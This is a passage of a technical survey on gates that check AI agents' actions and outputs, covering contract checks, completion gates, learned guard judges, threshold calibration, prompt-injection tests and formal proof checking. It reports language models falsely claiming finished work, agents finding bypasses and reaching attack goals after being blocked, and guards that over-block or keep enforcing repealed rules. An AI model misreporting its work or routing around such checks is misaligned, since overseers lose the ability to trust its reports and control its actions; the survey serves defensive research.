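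Contracts can also guard against changes in the tools. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) ties each approved tool to a versioned contract and to a digital fingerprint of the file that describes its interface. Ten checks compare each request with the contract on points such as the tool's name and version, the caller's permissions, the input format, declared side effects and the size of the message. The gate then chooses to block, review, warn or allow according to the most serious violation.

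Gupta constructed 45 requests, 35 of them faulty. The gate flagged all 35, blocking 29, sending three for review and issuing warnings for three, whereas checking the input format alone caught only eight. A warning still permits the call, so the gate would have held back 32 of the 35. It allowed all ten safe requests, but ten are too few to establish a low false-block rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

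The faults were also of the kinds that the checks look for. Suppose a bank starts reading transfer amounts in cents without changing the tool's name, version or description. All ten checks would pass, and the plumber would receive $2.50 instead of $250. The gate computes its fingerprints only at startup, so it does not detect later edits to the interface file until the next restart. The tested program only returns decisions, which the surrounding software has to enforce.

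### Accepting a task as complete

Language models often report that they have finished when they have not. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, measured this on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which agents use tools to produce files and other results. Seven current models met 80 to 86% of the 509 requirements in their instructions. They claimed to have completed the tasks 29 to 38 percentage points more often than their work passed the official tests.

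Li and colleagues built SpecHarness so that the agent does not decide for itself whether a task is complete. A language model first splits the instructions, tool manuals and workspace descriptions into short passages and extracts the requirements from each. A requirement becomes a hard obligation if it is mandatory, its details come from the source text, and a reliable program can check it. Ambiguous or subjective requirements remain advice. The method produced 250 hard obligations for SkillsBench. The researchers tested each checking program on correct results, deliberate violations, missing inputs and simulated errors before using it to block anything.

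SpecHarness does not count the agent's own statements or messages returned by its tools as evidence. A trusted program has to observe the actual result, and the approved checker has to return "passed" or "failed". If the checker crashes, the obligation stays open. SpecHarness also records which versions of the files each result depends on. In one task, the agent must build a web page that uses a local copy of a graphics library. If the page passes and the agent then edits it, the pass expires and the checker must run again. SpecHarness accepts the task only when every mandatory obligation has a current pass.

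This arrangement could help enforce the rule that the assistant must eventually confirm every payment. No gate on individual actions can enforce that rule, but a completion gate can keep the task "pay this month's invoices" open until the mail server shows a confirmation for each payment.

Some obligations also apply before an action, but SpecHarness can block the action in advance only if the agent has no other way to produce the same effect. The researchers ran 1,628 tests of this condition and found 11 bypasses, so they excluded the affected routes. SpecHarness could block actions in advance for 110 of the 250 obligations, and it checked the other 140 afterwards.

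The average pass rate across the seven models rose from 61.1% to 73.1% on SkillsBench and from 86.2% to 91.3% on GuideBench, which has 1,042 decisions governed by written guidelines. Every model improved on both. SpecHarness was also compared with other methods, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent. Agentic Rubrics and RvLLM check finished outputs, VeriMAP checks claims of completion, and SatLM uses a solver to work out the answer from formal rules. "Wrongly accepted" is the share of all runs that the system accepted but that failed the official test.

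| Method | SkillsBench: passed | SkillsBench: wrongly accepted | GuideBench: passed | GuideBench: wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 71.3% | 28.7% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 74.7% | 23.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| RvLLM | Not tested | Not tested | 90.5% | 7.8% |
| VeriMAP | 79.3% | 20.7% | 91.7% | 6.7% |
| AgentSpec | 78.2% | 24.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SatLM | Not tested | Not tested | 92.3% | 6.4% |
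| SpecHarness | 85.1% | 6.9% | 95.1% | 3.8% |

The pass rates are the strongest evidence here, because the official tests were not used to build or run the gate. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecHarness gained 13 SkillsBench tasks and lost one. But only SpecHarness let the agent see the checkers' detailed results during the run and repair its work, and it used about 1.5 times as many tokens as the agent alone. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from the gate rather than from feedback and extra attempts.

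Some of the figures for wrong acceptance cannot be right. A run cannot both pass and be wrongly accepted, so the shares of runs that pass and runs that are wrongly accepted cannot add up to more than 100%. For AgentSpec they add up to 102.3%. For a version of SpecHarness without its evidence-based record of obligations, the reported shares are 81.6% and 25.3%, which add up to 106.9%. The researchers' argument that this record prevents false acceptance depends largely on comparing that version with the full SpecHarness.

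By its own figures, SpecHarness misses many failures. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 13 SkillsBench tasks, and the gate accepted six of those failures. On GuideBench, the gate accepted about 40 of 51 wrong answers. Much of SpecHarness's benefit must come from helping the agent get more tasks right, since it is much worse at recognising the remaining failures.

### Rules learned from failures

People cannot foresee every mistake an agent will make, so some rules have to come from experience. In *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes rules after failures, and fixed code enforces them. For example, in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, an agent can end the run at once by selecting the object it is testing before it selects the thermometer. To add the missing rule, the model chooses one of six rule types, such as "A must come before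 B" or "do not repeat an action that changed nothing", and fills in the details. A fixed compiler then produces the gate, so the model does not write any code for it.

Before using a rule, MetaAct replays it on recorded runs. The rule must

- block at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs,
- block no more than 15% of the actions that had an effect in successful runs and the better failed ones, and
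- block no more than 10% of all actions in successful runs.

If the rule fails, the model gets the counterexamples and can try again, for up to three rounds in all. It must be given successful runs as well as failed ones. When an early experiment gave the model only failed runs from WebShop, a simulated online shop, the proposed rule wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful runs.

The most useful experiment compared putting lessons in the prompt with enforcing the same lessons in code, through a gate. In ScienceWorld, agents broke the rules in 70% of runs, whether or not the prompt contained the lessons, and in none with the gate. In WebShop, they broke the rules in 40% of runs without the lessons, 39% with them in the prompt and 1% with the gate. The low figures are partly a result of the method, because the same rules were used to block actions and to count violations. Task scores are a fairer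 test, and they rose by 10.1 points out of 100 in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the agent complied after the gate blocked an action and gave it the exact rule. Even with the rule, the agent complied within two retries 35% of the time in ScienceWorld and 88% in WebShop.

MetaAct found acceptable rules for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types. It found none for ALFWorld, a household simulation, so learned rules did not contribute to its 95.5% success rate there. Combining many rules can also make the gate block too many actions. When the researchers combined rules with overlapping scopes, the gate blocked more than half of all actions in 37% of runs.

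### Runtimes that made agents worse

Yu and colleagues found in July 2026 that a runtime designed to keep agents to a procedure can seriously harm the performance of weaker models. They converted the rules of simulated banks, hotels and other services into programs, and the runtime showed the agent only the part of the program it was working on. The runtime recorded departures from the procedure but never blocked an action, so the results are evidence of how guiding an agent through rules affects its performance, but they do not measure false blocks.

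The table compares the same program shown in full with the program shown piece by piece, on 125 banking tasks.

| Model | Full program | With the runtime | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.4% | 92.8% | +6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 88.8% | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8% | 54.4% | −14.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.2% | 48.8% | −26.4 |

Across seven kinds of service, the two stronger models improved significantly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also refused all 86 banking requests that it should have refused. The weaker models' success rates fell most on requests they should have carried out, from 69% to 23% for GPT-4o-mini and from 46% to 10% for Qwen2.5-7B.

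The weaker models were harmed even though they understood where they were in the procedure. They answered almost perfectly when the researchers asked them, but did not use that knowledge unprompted. GPT-4o-mini kept running checks after completing the requested action, and Qwen2.5-7B gave the current instructions little attention. Showing Qwen2.5-7B the full program below the current part did not help, and requiring the same bookkeeping without hiding anything did no significant harm. Yu and colleagues conclude that the runtime suits models that track their own progress unprompted, and they recommend testing each model for this first. Some of GPT-4o-mini's failures reached the right outcome through the wrong sequence of calls, but it is still 11 points worse off when those are counted as successes.

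A gate that blocks actions can do even more damage if its rules are poor. Zhao and colleagues tested AgentSpec with rules written by a language model. The agent completed none of the 100 WebShop tasks, while a standard agent without a gate completed 12%. On ALFWorld it completed 34%, compared with 85% without a gate. They adapted AgentSpec to these tasks themselves, as a competitor to their own method, so the adaptation may account for part of the loss. In the SkillsBench comparison, by contrast, AgentSpec raised the pass rate by about seven points. The quality of the rules and their fit to the task seem to matter more than the language they are written in.

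### Who writes the rules

Hand-written rules are often incomplete. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies this as a main limitation of Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Having a language model write the rules saves work, but errors then occur in the translation from prose to code.

Wang and colleagues measured such errors with OpenAI's o1, now an old model. o1's rules caught 87% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the hand-written driving rules had prevented them in all eight. For the household robot, the study reports a recall of 70.96% and a figure of 95.56% that it describes both as precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and as the share of risky cases caught. This leaves unclear whether the rules missed 29% of the risky cases, as the recall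 implies, or about 4%.

Some rules were too narrow. A rule to protect configuration files covered only the files named in the examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. Given the instruction "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A person would probably have guessed what the instruction meant, but the code applied the model's misreading every time.

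Newer models extract requirements well, at least from structured instructions. In the development tests for SpecHarness, GPT-5.6 Sol found 77 of 81 requirements that people had marked, and the weakest of seven models found 65. Turning a requirement into a working rule is harder. In MetaAct, 71% of the rejected rules blocked nothing in the failures they were supposed to prevent. Repeating the process produced the same rule types in all three attempts for only 2 of 20 task types, although the resulting gates agreed on 86% of individual actions.

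Yu and colleagues avoided translation errors by compiling rules that were already machine-readable, without using a language model. Someone still has to write the rules in that form, which is the difficult step for a company whose policy exists only as a PDF.

When no rule covers an action, the result depends on the system's default. If the bank added a tool for scheduling future transfers, the AgentSpec rule above would still apply only to the old transfer tool, so the assistant could schedule a $5,000 transfer without triggering it. Progent would block the new tool until someone allowed it. ToolContractGate would block a tool that had no contract, but it skips its check of side effects when a request doesn't declare them. If SpecHarness could not check a requirement, it would keep the requirement as advice and might accept the task with the requirement unmet.

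Blocking by default is usually safer for payments, and users notice when a rule is missing. Under AgentSpec, a missing rule may go unnoticed until money has left the account. But blocking by default also means that every new tool needs a rule before anyone can use it, which tempts people to write overly permissive rules.

### What the benchmark tasks leave out

Benchmarks contain far more violations than ordinary work does. When violations are rare, most of the calls a gate blocks may be acceptable, as with the emails flagged for personal data. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a case study, based mostly on synthetic events, in which an advisory checker marked 518 completion claims for blocking. Only two should have been blocked. The researchers did not give the checker the power to block.

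The tasks are also short. Each SkillsBench run starts with a fresh workspace and carries nothing over from earlier runs, and ToolContractGate's test consists of single requests. Neither therefore tests whether a gate keeps a correct total of a day's transfers or still works after a contact leaves the approved list.

The benchmarks mostly treat users' approval behavior as fixed. Progent's tests include automatic approval, automatic denial and careful review, but a user who has approved 40 harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. Most of the benchmark attacks also require a call outside the agent's normal permissions. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within those permissions, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. A forged invoice that raises the plumber's bill from $150 to $450 would be another such attack, since the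 payment would still be under the cap.

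## Measured errors of gates that rely on a learned judge

The gate that enforces the ban on emailing personal data relies on a learned judge, and Ray's enforceability theorem does not account for the judge's errors. If engineers lower the score at which the gate blocks an output, the gate stops more violations but also more acceptable outputs.

### The best possible trade-off

Suppose a judge gives only three scores, and engineers try it on 100 emails that contain personal data and 100 that do not.

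| Score | Emails with personal data | Harmless emails | Harmless emails blocked per violation caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 25 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Low | 5 | 75 | 15 |

A gate that blocks only high scores has a miss rate of 30% and a false-block rate of 5%. If it also blocks medium scores, the miss rate falls to 5% and the false-block rate rises to 25%. If it instead blocks each medium-scoring email with 50% probability, the miss rate is 17.5% and the false-block rate is 15%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of violations caught against the false-block rate for all such settings, and the AUC is the area under this curve.

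If the company accepts a miss rate of 5%, the gate has to catch 95 of the 100 violations. It blocks the fewest harmless emails if it starts with the groups that have the fewest harmless emails per violation, which means blocking all the high scores and then all the medium ones. Any other rule that catches 95 must let some of those emails through and catch the remaining violations among the low scores, where it blocks 15 harmless emails for each violation. This is an instance of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, which Ray uses to prove that no wrapper around a judge can beat the best curve for the information it uses. Code that rescales the score or adds further conditions on it still only chooses what share of each group to block.

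A score discards much of what is in the email, so a second judge that reads the same email may improve on the first judge's curve. In one of Ray's comparisons, averaging three judges' scores gave an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best single judge, although chance could explain the difference. But no combination of judges can beat the best curve achievable from the email alone. If nothing in the email shows whether the recipient is allowed to have the data, the gate needs another source of information.

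Ray tested how much it helps a judge to know the source of an instruction, using 123 pairs of tool calls. Each pair had the same action and text, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted tool's output in the other. A judge that sees only the action has to guess. A 7-billion-parameter judge that was also given the source ranked the unauthorised version as riskier 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. With the same information, a 3-billion-parameter judge scored 56.1% and a half-billion-parameter judge scored 50%. Extra information improves the best possible curve, but a weak judge may fail to use it.

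Benchmarks can have the same gap. PolicyGuardBench contains 12,000 recorded agent runs with policies to check them against. According to *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), one guard missed 9.9% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the compliant runs. But the visible information is enough to confirm the benchmark's label in only 4,640 cases, and it points to the opposite answer in another 207. Some of the guard's measured errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

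### Errors over a whole run

By the same calculation as for repeated attempts, a gate with a miss rate of 5% lets at least one violation through 64% of the time over 20 independent violating steps. If a share q of steps are violations, β is the miss rate and H is the number of steps, the chance is

1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ.

The 64% risk of missing at least one violation in a run of 20 steps applies to a component that keeps proposing violations. If only 1% of steps are violations, the risk falls to 1%. To keep the risk at 5% for a component that keeps proposing violations, the judge can miss no more than about 0.26% of them.

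False blocks also accumulate over a run. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly blocks 3% of acceptable outputs will interrupt 46% of harmless 20-step runs.

### Calibrating the threshold

Designers often choose a threshold such as 0.95 by hand, which, as *Taming Variability* (2025) notes, gives no guarantee about errors. Conformal calibration, the method behind the tests for unfamiliar images, sets the threshold from examples instead. Engineers collect n known violations, have the judge score them and sort the scores. For a target miss rate τ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

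k = (n + 1)τ, rounded down.

With 39 violations and a target of 5%, k is 2, so the gate blocks everything that scores at least as high as the second-lowest violation. If a new violation is exchangeable with the 39, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 ranks. The gate can miss the new violation only if it ranks in the lowest two, which has probability 2/40, or 5%.

As with the images, the guarantee holds even if the score is poor, though here a poor score leads to a low threshold and many false blocks. With too few examples, the gate meets the target only by blocking everything. For 18 violations, (n + 1)τ is 0.95, so k is zero and there is no score to use as a threshold.

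With a target of 5% for a single decision, the gate therefore needs at least 19 known violations before it can allow anything. For a run of 20 steps, Ray's simplest certificate divides the 5% among the steps, giving each a target of 0.25%, which requires 399 violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division, and 19 recorded runs can be enough. However, those runs must be exchangeable with future runs, which is a stronger assumption.

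Even for single decisions, the known violations must resemble those the gate will face. Examples of leaked phone numbers do not show how the judge will score medical notes. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore calibrates a separate threshold for each type of field in a tool call, so that good results on one type do not hide poor results on another. Hostile text raises miss rates, so a guarantee calibrated on ordinary violations does not cover attacks.

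The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. With 19 violations, the expected miss rate is 5%, but the threshold they get has a 38% chance of a true miss rate above 5% and a 13.5% chance of one above 10%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stronger guarantee that holds for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, but it requires a stricter threshold and usually more data. Engineers need at least 59 known violations to be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%.

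Certificates that look alike can limit different quantities. Ray's certificate limits the share of violations that get through. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* limits allowed violations as a share of all fields, so if 1% of fields were violations, a gate could meet a 2% limit by allowing everything. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) limits the average error among released outputs. Under its standard formula, a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 738 released calibration outputs, even if none contains an error.

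### Twenty-three judges on 132 items

Ray's main static test, published in July 2026, used AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday agent tasks with hidden instructions. Twenty-three judges, including open models, commercial models and dedicated guard models, scored the same 97 user requests and 35 attackers' goals. Their AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858 and did not rise steadily with model size. The test was too small to rank the judges reliably, and it did not show that any of them was better than Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with an AUC of 0.813.

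Ray then calibrated each judge on half of the items and tested it on the other half, over 500 splits. At the 5% target, every judge blocked everything, because calibration required at least 19 violations and half of the 35 is fewer than that. At the 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations but wrongly blocked 78% of acceptable requests. At 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the data do not confirm that it met the target. Only 26 of the 92 combinations of judge and target had an upper limit within the target without blocking everything.

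Learned judges do not always block most of the requests they receive. On 60 simpler tool calls that Ray compiled, a 7-billion-parameter judge calibrated to the same 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and blocked 3% of acceptable calls. The AgentDojo test was harder because the judges received only the text of each request, without the earlier conversation. Some of the attackers' goals contained no sign that they came from an attacker.

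### What happens after a block

In a closed-loop test, Ray ran a small agent on AgentDojo's tasks for 949 episodes per condition, with a gate in front of its tool calls.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls stopped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

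The stricter gate clearly reduced successful attacks, partly by stopping most of what the agent tried to do. If each attack had depended on a single call, stopping calls at random at the same rates would have left about 14 successful attacks, so the judge's choice of which calls to stop also helped. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so the stricter gate only cut task completion, from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's overall reduction in successful attacks could be due to chance. Stronger agents could give different results, since this one completed only a quarter of its tasks without any gate.

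The static scores predicted these results poorly. On the banking tasks, Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 0.92 and the 3-billion-parameter judge had 0.73. Yet even Gemma's strictest gate, which stopped 35% of calls, only reduced successful attacks from 12 to 9, while the smaller judge's gate stopped 91% of calls and every attack. This is partly because an AUC averages over all thresholds, while a gate uses only one.

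Blocks also change what the agent does next. Ray reran 389 episodes with and without each gate, pairing runs of the same task and attack. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the gate present, because the agent took a different course after a block. The lighter gate prevented 29 attacks, and 22 others succeeded only when it was present.

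Other experiments show how agents respond to being blocked. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests gates with formally verified rules, a small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. When the gate explained its refusals, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. If the gate relies on a fallible judge, each retry is another chance for the judge to wrongly allow the action. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tracked agents after a guard called AttriGuard blocked an action. In 12 of 13 cases where it blocked an unauthorised action, the agent then completed an authorised one. In all nine cases where it wrongly blocked an authorised action, the agent never achieved the authorised result.

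Ray proves that static scores and runs recorded without a gate are not, in general, enough to predict such effects. The proof uses the two systems that differ only after a block. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so a gate that must let no violation through has to block the first proposal in both systems. It can then allow everything in one system, but in the other it has to block again and risks a second false block.

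A gate can wrongly block fewer proposals if it keeps a record of its own blocks. In a two-step model that Ray analyses, the second proposal always gets the same low score, but it is a violation 60% of the time after a block on a high-scoring proposal and 2% after a block on a low-scoring one. With the risk of a violation held to 5%, a gate that stores the first score wrongly blocks 0.55 proposals per run on average, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

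Engineers can measure these effects without repeating every run. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, point out that if a gate ends each run at its first refusal, a log can show what the gate would do, because nothing happens after the refusal. The log must record whether any harm came before the stop. If the gate instead lets the agent try again, the log contains no examples of what follows a refusal. In their tests, a log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide whether either of two such gates was acceptable. Rerunning only the blocked episodes from saved states settled both cases, with half the agent calls a live test would have needed.

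### Guard models that read a written policy

Many guard models sort content into fixed categories such as violence or hate speech. Others take the operator's rules as input each time they judge something. OpenAI released one of these, gpt-oss-safeguard, with open weights in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it to developers who lack enough examples to train a classifier for each risk and who value the quality of decisions over speed. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced another, also called DynaGuard, along with DynaBench, a test of compliance with user-written rules.

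Four papers report tests from which both error rates can be calculated for several such judges. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,215 access requests for which conventional permission software supplies the right answer. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tests 14 models on 79,331 texts labelled as safe or unsafe. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares its own guard with others on DynaBench and on its own AdaptiveSafety, a set of 1,000 records of agent behaviour and user requests. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses 927 prompts to test its own judge, which applies a written data-protection policy to coding agents.

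| Test | Judge | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access requests (Jing and colleagues) | gpt-oss-safeguard | At most 4.0% | 22.7% |
| Access requests | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Unsafe text (Harsh and colleagues) | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 75.1% | 7% or 21% |
| AdaptiveSafety | GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 41.6% |
| AdaptiveSafety | DynaGuard-8B | 27.0% | 44.8% |
| AdaptiveSafety | AdaGuard-8B | 17.8% | 3.2% |
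| DynaBench | GPT-5.2 | 25.1% | 9.1% |
| DynaBench | DynaGuard-8B | 31.1% | 9.1% |
| DynaBench | AdaGuard-8B | 25.1% | 21.4% |
| Data protection | PolicyGuard | 3.5% | 3.0% |

A judge's error rates do not carry over from one set of rules to another. GPT-5.2 missed few violations on AdaptiveSafety but blocked too much, while on DynaBench it did the reverse. AdaGuard's developers had trained it on AdaptiveSafety's training examples, and its false-block rate was nearly seven times as high on DynaBench as on AdaptiveSafety. AdaGuard and PolicyGuard each look best on their own developers' tests. Many of the AdaptiveSafety records also include the results of the agent's actions, which a gate would not yet have when it decides.

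The 75% miss rate for gpt-oss-safeguard may partly reflect how the test labelled texts. Most of them come from a collection with automatic toxicity scores, and the researchers counted a text as unsafe if its score exceeded 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.3, 91% of the whole set would count as unsafe, and with 0.7 only 24.5% would. A judge that applies a written policy may reasonably accept a rude sentence that such a cutoff labels unsafe. The false-block rate is uncertain because the published precision and accuracy imply 7%, while the published table of correct and incorrect decisions implies 21%. In *BELLS-O* (2026), the same 20-billion-parameter model caught between 71% and 99% of harmful outputs, depending on the type of harm.

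Adding a second judge can make a gate worse. Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard to approve each access request. This removed the only wrong approval but blocked 171 more lawful requests, raising the false-block rate from 1.3% to 23.6%. Two judges can provide more information than one, but requiring both to approve is only one way to use it.

A low miss rate may not reflect good judgement. In another test, Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to justify its decisions in a set format. None of 80 forbidden requests got through, but only 10 of 80 lawful ones did. The gate stopped 58 of the forbidden requests because it could not parse the model's answer, and only 22 because the model refused them. When the researchers forced valid formatting during generation, 71 lawful requests got through and still no forbidden ones. But in three later runs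 with valid formatting, the model allowed up to six forbidden requests.

### Whether the judge applies the policy it reads

A judge may flag an output because of what it learned in training, regardless of the policy it is given. When PolicyGuard's developers replaced its policy with irrelevant text of the same length, the judge still caught 59.2% of violations, about as many as with a one-line instruction, and wrongly blocked 13.8% of acceptable prompts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) removed the violated rule from the policy in 182 cases that a guard called LPG-4B had flagged. The verdict changed to "safe" in only 44.5% of them. A guard may therefore keep enforcing a rule after an operator repeals it.

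Few benchmarks thoroughly test whether a model can apply a policy supplied at run time. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gave gpt-oss-safeguard one broad policy for all three of its datasets, and it lists policies supplied at run time among the things future benchmarks should test. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test, built from 1,000 conversations. The model had to name exactly the rules each conversation broke, usually five to seven. The policies came in three versions: independent rules, rules with exceptions and conditions, and similar rules in an invented vocabulary that models could not know from training.

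| Judge | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These shares of exact answers understate how well the models would work as gates, because a gate can correctly block an output after finding only one of six broken rules. But a wrong answer about an exception can still reverse the gate's decision. Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it did not apply. If an exception allows the assistant to email personal data to an unapproved recipient whom the user has confirmed in writing, such a judge might mistake "as discussed with Novak" for written confirmation.

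gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions and conditions much better when it judged one rule at a time, partly because the researchers supplied each rule with the parts of the policy that affected it. But the policies with exceptions and conditions averaged 29 rules, so a gate that worked this way would need about 29 calls to the judge per output.

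## Cases where outputs are accepted after a proof check or a test suite

Ordinary code can check some outputs, so accepting or rejecting them does not require a judge to interpret a policy. A language model can write an attempted proof of a theorem in a form that a program can check step by step. When the model attempts to fix a bug, the project's test suite can run the new code. Neither check depends on trusting the model, but one covers much more of what people want from the work than the other.

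### How a small checker replaces trust in the author

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 may take many attempts, but anyone given 83 × 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, even if they don't trust its source.

A formal proof extends this to whole arguments. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as "from p, and p implies q, conclude q". The checking program needs the rules but not the idea behind the proof.

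In Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, the program that checks proofs is called the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean is built around this small trusted program, and that no proof counts until the kernel has checked it. The software that finds proofs can therefore be as complicated and unreliable as a language model. The kernel checks each proof against the statement of the theorem, which serves as the declared specification.

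### Proof-carrying code

George Necula applied this idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). One of Necula's examples was the packet filter, a small program that selects network messages and may run inside the operating system, where a faulty program can do great damage. The method lets a computer accept such a program from a stranger:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that the filter may read only the memory holding the current message.
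2. The producer sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host derives a formula from the program's code. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula, and the host then runs the program.

Suppose a message has n bytes and the filter reads the byte at position i, counting from zero. The formula then requires i < n at the read. The proof is short if the filter compares i with n first, but no valid proof exists if it skips that comparison and i can be n or greater. Because the host derives the formula from the code it received, an attacker cannot get a harmful program accepted by attaching the proof of a harmless one.

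The check happens once, before the filter runs, so an accepted filter needs no memory checks while running. But the check guarantees only that the filter obeys the policy. A filter that discards every message it should keep can still pass if it never reads forbidden memory.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* describes what is missing with two sets of behaviours. L_min contains what the system must be able to do, and L_max what it is permitted to do. A full specification requires

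L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max,

where L_system is what the system can actually do. Necula's memory policy sets only the upper bound, which a useless program can satisfy.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has real part ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge called the argument "incredibly long" and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

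Lean's users certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.)

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
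- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Comparing the statements guards against a file that uses the name "Riemann hypothesis" for an easier statement. Compiling a Lean file can run code written by its author, but the exported proof is inert data, so malicious code in the source files cannot interfere with the checkers.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and Lean's kernel accepted every one. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the results depend. In a check by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, described in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), nanoda took less than 28 minutes.

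On November 25, Anthropic researchers and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein checked this version, and six kernels accepted it.

### What people still had to verify

No checker can determine whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by it, so people have to read the statement. That was manageable for this proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray's interactive map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. The definitions behind it are in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the specification to suit the proof.

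People also had to check the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. A dishonest author could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom, and Lean would then accept a one-line proof of it. Rubinstein and Sutherland both found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, since a changed definition could have changed the meaning of the statement.

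Formal statements are easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The error is harmless to a reader of proofs, because a sound checker will reject any proof of the statement. An error that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the statement covered only positive numbers and values of n that are multiples of 4, Lean would accept a proof that covered only a case Fermat himself could prove.

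The amount of reading also varies greatly. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and in mid-November Xena reported no known claim that anyone had carefully checked all the important ones. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who assumed that the main theorem had been checked whenever a result came with Lean code would have been wrong for about one result in eight.

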